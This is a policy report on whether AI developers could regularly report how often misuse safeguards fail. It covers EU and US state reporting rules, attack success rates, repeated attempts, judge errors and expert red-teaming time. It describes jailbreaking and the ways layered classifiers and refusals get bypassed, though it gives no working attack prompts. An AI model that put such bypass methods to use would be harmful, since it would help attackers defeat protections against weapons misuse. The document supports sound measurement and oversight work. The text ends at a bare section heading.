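# Measuring how often AI misuse safeguards fail, for regular reporting to a regulator

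## Misuse safeguards and what developers must report about them today

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops a user from getting harmful help from an AI model. Governments worry most about help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, because the strongest models can now be useful to an attacker in these fields. In one experiment from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, people without expertise tried to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those helped by a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those who had only the internet.

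Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore add safeguards to their models, but testers regularly get past them. The Institute, a British government body that tests leading models, broke the safeguards of every system it tried. Yet none of the three laws described below, in the EU, California and New York, requires developers to tell a regulator how often their safeguards fail. Whether developers could report that number on a fixed schedule, and whether it would be useful, depends a good deal on what counts as a failure, which in turn depends on how the safeguards work.

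### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose that someone with no laboratory training opens a chatbot and asks for help in making a dangerous virus.

The first obstacle may be a check on who is asking, applied before the model receives the request. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers' safety policies from the research organisation METR, describes an imaginary developer that offers its model's advanced biology skills only to customers whose identity it has checked. The developer sends biology requests from anyone else to a weaker model. If the user in this example has not passed such a check, the request goes to a model that cannot help much.

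If the request does go to the strong model, an input classifier may check it first. A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If the input classifier doesn't block the request, the main model may still decline it, because developers train it to refuse harmful requests. This is called trained refusal. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier can check the answer and cut it off before the user sees it. This helps when a request looks innocent and only the answer shows that it is harmful.

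Two more layers work more slowly. Under account enforcement, the developer bans a user who keeps sending harmful requests, and in METR's template it may also pass the case to the police. In later review, staff or software search stored conversations for misuse that the live checks missed. Both layers can stop the next harmful answer but can't take back one the user has already read.

Few models have all of these safeguards for every subject. METR asks its hypothetical developer for "best-effort" refusal training and filtering against cyber attacks, but for robust filters and thousands of hours of adversarial testing against chemical and biological weapons misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found the same unevenness in real products, where an extra classifier may cover one kind of misuse and leave others much more exposed. Almost none of these safeguards remain with open-weight models, which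 anyone can download and run. Whoever has the weights can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer cannot repair copies it no longer hosts.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its misuse safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. An attacker planning a weapon has many questions, and a jailbreak that works for only one leaves the rest unanswered. The universal jailbreaks that the Institute's testers found produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The testers also found systems that answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

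The failure rates of separate safeguard layers are not enough to work out how often the whole product fails. Suppose each of three layers misses one harmful request in ten (an invented figure). If their misses were independent, one request in a thousand would get through all three. If they all missed the same requests, one in ten would. The misses are unlikely to be independent, because a request that is hard for one layer to recognise will often be hard for the next, and a good jailbreak is one that somebody has refined until it gets past every layer. Finding where a product lies between those two figures requires testing all its layers together.

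Whether a safeguard counts as having failed can also depend on timing. If a user reads a full harmful answer at noon and the developer bans the account at one o'clock, the developer might count that as a success for its monitoring, while a tester who counts harmful answers would call it a failure. Both are reasonable, so whoever publishes a failure rate has to choose which to use.

### Harmful help given and harmless requests blocked

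So far "failure" has meant that safeguards let harmful help through. Safeguards also fail when they block an ordinary question from a student, a doctor or a vaccine researcher. The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the safeguards let through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that they block.

The miss rate is measured against harmful conversations and the false-positive rate against harmless ones, which can be far more numerous. Suppose a developer's users have a million conversations about biology in a month, of which 100 are truly harmful. If the safeguards stop 90 of these, the miss rate is 10%. If they also block 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, the false-positive rate is only about 0.5%, but more than 98% of the blocked conversations are harmless. A developer that hears every day from customers who were wrongly blocked has a strong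 reason to loosen its filters, which would probably raise the miss rate.

A miss rate alone would be a bad basis for regulation, because a model that refuses every question about biology has a miss rate of zero. The trade-off between blocking misuse and serving legitimate users is sharper in some subjects than in others. The UK AI Security Institute points out that misuse is easier to block without hurting other users when few legitimate requests resemble it. This is harder in cyber security, because defenders and attackers both need to find the weak points in code.

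Not every safeguard failure enables someone to obtain a weapon. The Institute warns that a model complying with a harmful request does not show that the answer was correct or that a novice could have used it.

### What a regulator would do with an indicator

An indicator here is a number with a fixed definition, reported on a fixed schedule, that can trigger closer oversight. Nuclear regulators use the count of unplanned reactor shutdowns this way. A high count in one quarter gives inspectors reason to examine a plant, but does not prove that the plant is dangerous.

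The most obvious use of regular reporting on AI safeguards is to follow a trend. A safeguard can weaken while the developer changes nothing, because new jailbreaks spread among users, and a test on the day of release cannot detect that. Regulators would also like to compare firms. The UK AI Security Institute found that some very recent systems fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. It did not name the systems, so readers cannot tell which developers have weaker safeguards. A model's general ability is also a poor guide. The Institute found that scores on a hard science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them.

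The last use of an indicator is to help the regulator decide where to inspect. No regulator has the staff to attack every model every month, so it can start with a firm whose failure rate has worsened. This gives firms a reason to keep the reported rate low, and a firm that chooses its own test and grades its own results can do that without improving its safeguards. An indicator's usefulness therefore depends heavily on who defines it, and at present the law mostly leaves that to the developer.

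### European Union

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code drawn up by independent experts, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Developers that don't sign must prove compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The duties began in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them for new models in August 2026 and gains it for older models in August 2027, according to *General-Purpose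 AI Code of Practice now available*, from the Portuguese trade agency AICEP.

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report must describe all their safety mitigations, the limits of each, and how the mitigations are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Samwald and colleagues give jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. Signatories must test this robustness, more thoroughly the more their case for release relies on the safeguards, and must consider whether anyone has already circumvented them. They must also provide every test result relevant to the risk, an account of how they ran and scored the test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

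So if a signatory has measured how often jailbreaks succeed against its model, and the result matters to the risk, the AI Office should receive it. But the chapter doesn't set a standard test, a minimum number of attempts, a maximum acceptable success rate or a rule about who judges the answers. One firm can report a success rate from thousands of automated prompts, another can describe three weeks' work by a team of specialists, and both may comply. The drafters left out numerical targets on purpose. In March 2025, the chairs told readers of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) not to expect key performance indicators in the final version and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

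The European schedule comes closest to what an indicator would need. A signatory must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception fits safeguards badly, because no update is due if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed, and a jailbreak that spreads online does not obviously change any of these. Arguably it could change affordances, since Samwald and colleagues list vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". A signatory must also send an update whenever it has reason to think that its case for release no longer holds. A serious jailbreak could trigger this duty, but the signatory is the first to judge whether it has.

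Developers must report serious incidents sooner. The first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and need not mention safeguards. The analysis of how someone circumvented them, along with any related data on near misses, can wait for a later report. Developers must publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove whatever they need to from it to protect their safeguards and trade secrets.

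### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) came first, signed on September 29, 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

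These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they apply safeguards against catastrophic risk and how they use outsiders to check that the safeguards work. They must review it once a year. With each new or substantially changed model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. The summary covers jailbreak tests only if the developer's own framework makes them part of the assessment, and no provision requires developers to report a failure rate.

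Under the act, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the developer's own use of its models. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summary does not cover what members of the public get out of the models.

Incident reports leave a similar gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. For misuse by a user, the relevant definition is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If a model gives a user expert help with a weapon and the police make an arrest before anyone is hurt, the developer has nothing to report under this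 definition, even though the safeguards failed about as badly as they can.

The California Legislature called in its findings for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act standardises only the topics that developers report on, not the measurements. It may even discourage firms from volunteering measurements. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the state could enforce a promise in the framework to keep failures below some rate, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against making one.

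New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is close to a copy. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's statute page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Its duties therefore do not bind anyone yet, as of December 2026, but large developers can already register, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

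The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the same published framework, report with each new model and quarterly summary of internal use as California's law, but the summary goes to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Its definition of a critical safety incident matches California's, so developers would not have to report the arrest in the example above in New York either. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The sections on transparency and reporting do not require developers to report a failure rate.

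New York gives its office slightly more discretion. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years, and it must contain "all the information required by the office". The items the New York State Senate then lists are names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it is far from clear that the office could use the statement to ask about safeguards. From 2028 the office must also send a yearly report to the governor and leading legislators, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

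## Automated tests and what an attack success rate measures

If a regulator asked developers for a failure rate, the easiest one to produce would come from an automated test. The tester starts with a list of harmful requests, called goals, such as a few hundred questions about making weapons or breaking into computers. A program sends each goal to the model, either as written or reworked using a known jailbreak, and saves the answer. A judge, usually another AI model, decides whether the answer counts as a safeguard failure. The attack success rate is the share of goals, or sometimes of attempts, that the judge counts as failures. Once the program exists, running it takes no special skills, so a developer could repeat the test every month.

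An attack success rate depends on the test as well as on the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, asked when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates, and concluded that the evidence often doesn't support the comparisons researchers draw. A regulator would rely on the same kind of comparison.

### Four choices behind one percentage

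Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft treat an attack success rate as an estimate. Doctors use the three-year survival rate in a drug trial to estimate other patients' chances of surviving that long. In the same way, a test on 200 harmful requests estimates the probability that the safeguards would fail on requests of that kind. Four choices determine which probability the test estimates.

The tester has to define success, which might mean any answer that isn't a refusal or only an answer that would really help an attacker. The tester also picks the goals, which represent a wider population of harmful requests even if nobody has specified that population. The tester sets the conditions too, such as what the attacker knows, which jailbreaks the attacker may use and how the model is set up. If the test makes several attempts at each goal, the tester must also decide how to combine them into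 one verdict. Two tests that differ in any of these choices estimate different probabilities, although both results are called attack success rates.

Mistakes in choosing the goals are easy to miss. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering one would clearly have broken the rules, but seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for two early OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented it as a failure to enforce the company's policy. Many of the successes they counted were probably answers that the policy allowed.

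Failure rates for different subject areas are also hard to compare, because few testers match the difficulty of the requests. If a model fails on 2% of chemical requests and 6% of cyber requests, the chemical safeguards may be stronger, or the cyber requests may have been easier to get answered. The comparison would be sound if both sets were representative samples of what users ask, because the rates would then describe ordinary use. But most testers write their own requests or take them from a public list.

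### Counting attempts

The phrase "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Jailbreak researchers mostly report the share of goals that the attacker reached, and they often count a goal as reached if any one of many attempts worked. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a goal succeeds, and K the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

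1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, a single attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 392, even though the safeguards are equally strong in all three cases.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison. In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with GCG, then a leading attack, on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model that Meta released that year. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues later examined how each figure was produced. For GCG, Huang and colleagues had generated one answer per goal. For their own attack they had generated 392 answers per goal, eight under each of 49 settings of the model, and a scoring program had picked the most harmful one for the judge. So 0.31 estimates the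 chance that one answer is harmful, while 0.89 estimates, roughly, the chance that at least one answer in 392 is. GCG may well be the weaker attack, but we can't conclude that from two figures that measure different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, taking 49 answers per goal under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 0.2 under almost all settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 climbed as the settings made the answers more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many goals but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts. Most of the added vulnerability that Huang and colleagues had attributed to certain settings came from the way they counted successes.

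Sending a plain request many times can work almost as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues ranked 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 attempts per goal, but sent the plain request only once as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 and the baseline 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers, the score was 0.83. They used a different judge, so the 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 0.6.

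Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect with 50 other goals and ordinary settings. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when they sent each plain request once, but when they sent each one 100 times, half the goals got at least one answer that their most careful judge counted as harmful. Llama 2 is an old model, and the best-protected models of late 2026 fail on only a few attempts in a hundred even under attack. Repeated attempts still make at least one failure more likely, and an attacker with a script can make a hundred attempts in an afternoon if nobody bans the account.

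One weakness of the formula is that it treats all goals as equally hard. Suppose an attack always works on 1% of the goals and never works on the rest. The success rate is then 1% whether testers make one attempt per goal or 392. A regulator therefore can't infer from a single-attempt rate what a persistent attacker would achieve, so testers have to measure it with repeated attempts.

### Equal budgets and the choice of settings

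One remedy is to give every attack the same number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published attacks this way, using 200 goals from HarmBench, a public collection. Each attack could make up to 100 calls to the target model per goal, where a call is one prompt and one answer. The paper recorded the success rate after every call, which gives a curve instead of a single figure.

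Which attack looked stronger depended on how many calls the test allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, an attack called TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of the goals after five calls, against 43.5% for one called Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. Nguyen and colleagues produced a bigger reversal with two other attacks. The first led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 answers per goal and the second only one. It trailed by 50 points when both could collect five, but the researchers had also simplified the first attack's search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

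He and colleagues counted calls to the target model because every attack has to make them, and an outsider can count them even on a closed model, where only the developer knows how much computing is used. Calls are also limited in practice, because a stream of suspicious prompts can get the attacker banned. But many attacks also use a second AI model to write the prompts. Of these, the attack that needed the fewest calls to the target, under four on average, used its own model heavily. No attack of this type had both the fewest calls to the target and the lightest use of its own model.

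A regulator should ask for the curve, or at least for the rate at a few fixed points such as 1, 10 and 100 calls. Two firms' figures at the same point would then at least be based on the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend that testers match the number of answers and report how failures accumulate when someone keeps asking.

The choice of an attack's settings can matter as much as the number of calls. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one attack under 36 combinations of settings against three small open-weight models, with 100 goals from HarmBench. For each model, they calculated the success rate under the best combination, the average success rate across all 36, and the share of goals the attack achieved under at least one combination.

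| Model | Best setting | Average setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

With the same model, attack, goals and judge, a developer could honestly report a success rate of 3%, 17% or 43% for Llama-3.1-8B. These are the average rate across the attack's settings, the rate for the best setting, and the share of goals reached by at least one setting. Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish all three figures, along with the gap between the best and the average as a share of the best. That share was 0.80 or more on all three models, so reporting only the best setting would overstate average performance by a factor of about five or more. The gap was smaller for another attack, PAIR, which had nine combinations of settings. On Mistral-7B, PAIR's best setting reached 69% of goals,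 the average was 40%, and at least one setting succeeded on 88%.

Maple and colleagues interpret the high combined figures as evidence that different settings succeed on different requests. That may be true, but repetition alone could also explain the figures, because 36 settings are also 36 attempts. If every attempt on Llama-3.1-8B had the average 2.69% chance of success, independently of the others, about 63% of the goals would succeed at least once, more than the 43% that did. Running the best setting 36 times and counting how many goals succeed would separate the two explanations. Whatever the explanation, an attacker can try all 36 settings, so a developer that reports only the average leaves out most of that risk.

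### The judge's errors

Even with the attempts settled, the rate depends on a judge that makes mistakes. Let a be the true share of answers that are safeguard failures. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as failures, which has nothing to do with how often the safeguards block harmless users. For a test with one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the tester should expect to see:

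expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

They imagine two equally safe systems, each failing on half the goals (a = 0.5), and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. One system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. The judge is equally accurate on both, but it misses more real failures on the first and counts more safe answers as failures on the second. A firm that tells a regulator only that its judge is 80% accurate therefore leaves out the error rates the regulator needs to interpret the scores.

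The judge's false positives distort the reported rate more as safeguards improve. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model fails on 1% of goals, and that the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. The expected reported rate is 0.9% plus 1.98%, or about 2.9%. That is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the reported failures are the judge's mistakes. Repeated attempts at each goal increase the error. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. A model that never failed could therefore appear to fail on most goals if each goal were attempted 100 times and one flagged answer counted as a failure.

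The tester can correct for the judge's errors by rearranging the formula to a = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which again gives 0.5 for both of the imagined systems. This requires the judge's two error rates for each model, so people have to check a sample of each model's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and each type of jailbreak, but found that researchers rarely do.

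Judges do make more errors on some models than on others. In tests of models from 2023 and 2024, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified one kind of safe answer from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. They also scored one attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

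Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge alone can change a result, using eight attacks, three open-weight models and 50 goals. Their simplest judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and the third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was. For one attack, the phrase-matching judge counted 96.0% of the cases as successes, the classifier 62.7% and Qwen3 2.7%. The researchers then read the 50 answers that a scoring program had picked out from one model. In 31 of them, the model had restated the request instead of answering it, which is not a refusal but is no use to an attacker.

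A regulator can't solve this by requiring the strictest judge, because none of the three was always the strictest. For another attack, the classifier found no successes on any model, while Qwen3 put the success rate at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no answers that people had marked right or wrong, so they could show that the judges disagreed but not which one to trust.

A judge built on a language model can also give different verdicts on the same answer, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, tested this with four attacks, five open-weight models and two judges. They compared the success rate when a jailbreak needed one harmful verdict to count with the rate when it needed ten in a row. Requiring ten lowered the rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tried. The PAIR attack's success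 rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

Removing the randomness from the judge eliminated the drop. With randomness at the highest level tested, and ten harmful verdicts still required, the success rate for one attack fell from 86% to 32%. A drop is expected because a judge that flags a borderline answer nine times in ten will flag it ten times in a row only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

Monteuuis and colleagues take this as a sign that published rates are too high. Their result seems to be evidence about judges more than about jailbreaks, since the whole drop came from the judge's inconsistency. Turning off the judge's randomness is an easy remedy, but it makes the verdicts repeatable without making them correct. The test also used only ten prompts and five random starting points, so one changed verdict could move the rate for a single run by ten percentage points. The attacks stayed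 in the same order throughout, so a noisy judge may affect rankings less than absolute rates. However, a regulator needs the absolute rate to tell whether a firm has stayed below a limit.

### Current results and what they count

Several outside organisations now publish results for current models, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closest to giving a plain failure rate. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, has run 54 models through two benchmarks, one on chemical weapons and one on biological weapons. It attacks the models with jailbreaks, some in a single message and some over a longer conversation, and draws on attacks from its own public competitions. It publishes the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical benchmark and 2.9% on the biological one. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored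 2.3% and 3.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

These rates are low partly because they count only one attempt per goal. If every chemical goal were equally hard and attempts were independent, 50 attempts would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on about 51% of the goals and Gemini 4 Neon's on about 95%. If instead each model's safeguards always failed on a few goals and never on the rest, the rates would stay at 1.4% and 5.7% however often the attacker tried. The actual rates after 50 attempts presumably fall between these extremes, but they can't be calculated from a one-attempt rate. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because the same tester ran the same benchmarks on both within a day or so, though the judge could still make more mistakes on one model than on the other.

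Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of developers' training data. This protects the benchmark from a failure that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, in which a developer trains a new model on the test, perhaps unknowingly, raising the score without improving the safeguards. But it also prevents outsiders from reading the requests to check that they are really harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with the ten political ones. A regulator could instead inspect the items in confidence.

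Cyber security tests need a more careful definition of success. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test by Scale AI, a company that sells such testing to AI developers. In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models, one message at a time. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker skill and 20 tactics for getting the model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers and counted a violation only if the answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Scale published these figures without naming the models.

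Since defenders and attackers ask for similar things, graders in Scale's wider framework for scoring conversations first rate the request without seeing the answer. Oathout and colleagues explain that a dangerous answer makes a request look more malicious than it was, and a harmless one makes it look more innocent. The graders then assess how much work the answer leaves for the user. A working program that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user had named a target. A judge that looked only at the answer would give both cases the same score.

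The Safety Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also accounts for blocked harmless requests. It launched on December 1, 2026 with the article *Toward a safer future* (2026) and combines five evaluations. One of them, Scale Labs' FORTRESS, tests safeguards on national security risks as well as wrongful refusals. Another tests whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the first.

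A combined score is useful to a customer choosing a model, but it hides the miss rate. Suppose, with invented weights, that refusals of harmful requests count for 70% of the score and answers to harmless ones for 30%. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers 70% of the harmless ones scores 91. A model that refuses 94% of the harmful requests and answers 84% of the harmless ones also scores 91, although it lets through six harmful requests in a hundred. A regulator would need the two shares separately. The index also covers self-harm and child safety as well as weapons and cyber attacks, so a change in it may not reflect a change in the misuse that worries governments most.

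Test conditions also differ between models. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models on its own machines without classifiers, reasoning that a motivated attacker would reach each model this way. That choice is reasonable, but it means a low score for an open-weight model describes the model without added safeguards. The same model might fail much less often if a company hosted it behind good classifiers.

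The industry consortium MLCommons measures how much a model's safety score falls under attack. It scores each model on ordinary harmful requests, scores it again using widely known jailbreaks, and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them scored lower under attack. The results page for text, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, does not name the systems, so outsiders cannot use it to compare firms.

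The gap between a model's failure rates on plain requests and under attack shows a weakness that a test with plain requests alone misses. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under attack. But used as an indicator, the gap could favour a firm whose model is less safe. A model that fails on 40% of plain requests and 45% under attack has a gap of five points, while one that goes from 2% to 12% has a gap of ten points and is much safer. The rate under attack therefore has to be reported alongside the gap.

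### Following a trend, and attackers who adapt

An automated test is best suited to tracking one product over time. If the developer keeps the goals, the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge the same, any bias in the test stays roughly constant, which reduces most of the problems of comparison. A run costs little, so the developer can repeat it after every update and catch changes that accidentally weaken the safeguards. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a report from a company that sells AI security products, suggests that organisations publish success rates for each family of attack with every new model, and delay deployment if the rates for the three most effective procedures get worse.

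The test has to be large enough to detect a change in the failure rate. Suppose a developer's true failure rate is 1% and it draws 1,849 fresh prompts every quarter, as many as Scale used. The measured rate would then usually fall between about 0.5% and 1.5% by chance, so a rise to 2% would probably stand out. With 50 prompts, one extra failure raises the measured rate by two percentage points, and the same rise could not be distinguished from chance variation. Even zero failures in 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

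The judge must stay the same too. If a developer replaces an old judge with a better one, the failure rate may suddenly rise or fall even though the safeguards haven't changed. Developers should save the models' responses and have both judges score the same set, which shows how much of the change is due to the judge. This requires detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments partly because the logs from earlier studies weren't enough to recompute the rates.

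In February 2026, MLCommons published a method for sorting single-message jailbreaks by how they work, with each jailbreak in exactly one category. Two laboratories that follow it should test a similar mix of attacks. The method also calls for running each model with and without the attack, and for checking the judge separately on each family of attacks, because an average can hide a type of answer that the judge regularly gets wrong. MLCommons says this release is not a benchmark, so it has no scores for a regulator to use yet.

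A list of attacks kept fixed so that results can be compared over time also goes out of date. Developers can block the listed jailbreaks one by one, which lowers the reported rate even if new jailbreaks work as well as before. This is especially likely when the list is public. Adding new attacks keeps the test relevant, but the results can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones. A developer could report two rates, one for an unchanged set of attacks and one for a set that the tester renews each quarter, and a regulator could watch whether the gap between them grows.

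Neither figure would give an upper limit on what attackers can do. He and colleagues tested attacks on one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. An attack called Rainbow Teaming, which had reached 98% of the goals on a large Llama model, reached none of them in 100 calls. Another attack, with the same limit and the same judge, reached 97%. A developer that had tested only with Rainbow Teaming would have reported a failure rate of zero for a model that failed almost every time against the other attack. The highest rate any test has found is therefore a minimum for how vulnerable the model is.

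Some automated attacks use the model's last answer to write the next prompt, but they adapt only in the ways their designers built in. Cisco points out that widely used safety benchmarks only send a single message and record the reply, and argues that they understate the risk from attackers who keep adjusting. On a real service, repeated attacks may also get an account banned. A test that uses an account the developer has agreed not to ban leaves out this safeguard and may make the product look weaker than it is. To learn how a determined attacker would fare, testers also have to measure the attacker's effort. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* does this by giving a dollar cost for breaking each model.

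## Expert testing: the time and money needed to break a safeguard

Expert red teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, change their approach when it fails and stop when one works. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has so far found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. If a regulator asked what share of systems these experts could break, the answer would be 100% for every developer. It would stay at 100% even as safeguards improved, until the experts failed to break a system.

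The work needed to break a safeguard varies, so testers can record how many hours or dollars they spent before finding the first universal jailbreak. Burglary ratings for safes work similarly. A 30-minute rating means that professionals with tools failed to get in for 30 minutes, not that the safe can't be opened.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The Institute's main comparison covers two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes on the first model, because a publicly known technique worked. The second model took over seven hours, and the testers had to develop a new jailbreak. Both jailbreaks performed about equally well, so a success rate would have shown almost no difference between the models, even though the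 second took about 40 times as much expert effort to break.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the Institute's red team, gives more of these times. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. On a single model, the safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, and those against other kinds of harmful request took about 10 minutes. Open-weight models were very quick to break, but the Institute found that some closed models were about as quick to break, either because the developer had defended them poorly or because the request was on a less protected subject.

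If a developer reported "five hours" for such a model, the figure would be accurate for biology, but a regulator that applied it to the whole product would be wrong by a factor of 30. Developers therefore have to report effort separately for each subject.

The weak link between capability and resistance mentioned earlier (R² = 0.097) comes from a public competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked models in a range of situations. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, according to Davies, but the difference was small compared with the 40-fold change in hours. The competition is only indirect evidence about expert hours, because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how long they took.

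Fewer results are available from 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which carries reporting by The New York Times, says the red team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips in about six hours. This time and the earlier seven hours don't show a trend, because one request was about hacking and the other about biology. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 described breaking the model's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", after tests that included one by UK AISI. UK AISI had not listed a second trends report by late October 2026, and the first covers models only up to 2025.

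### What FAR.AI's dollar figures count

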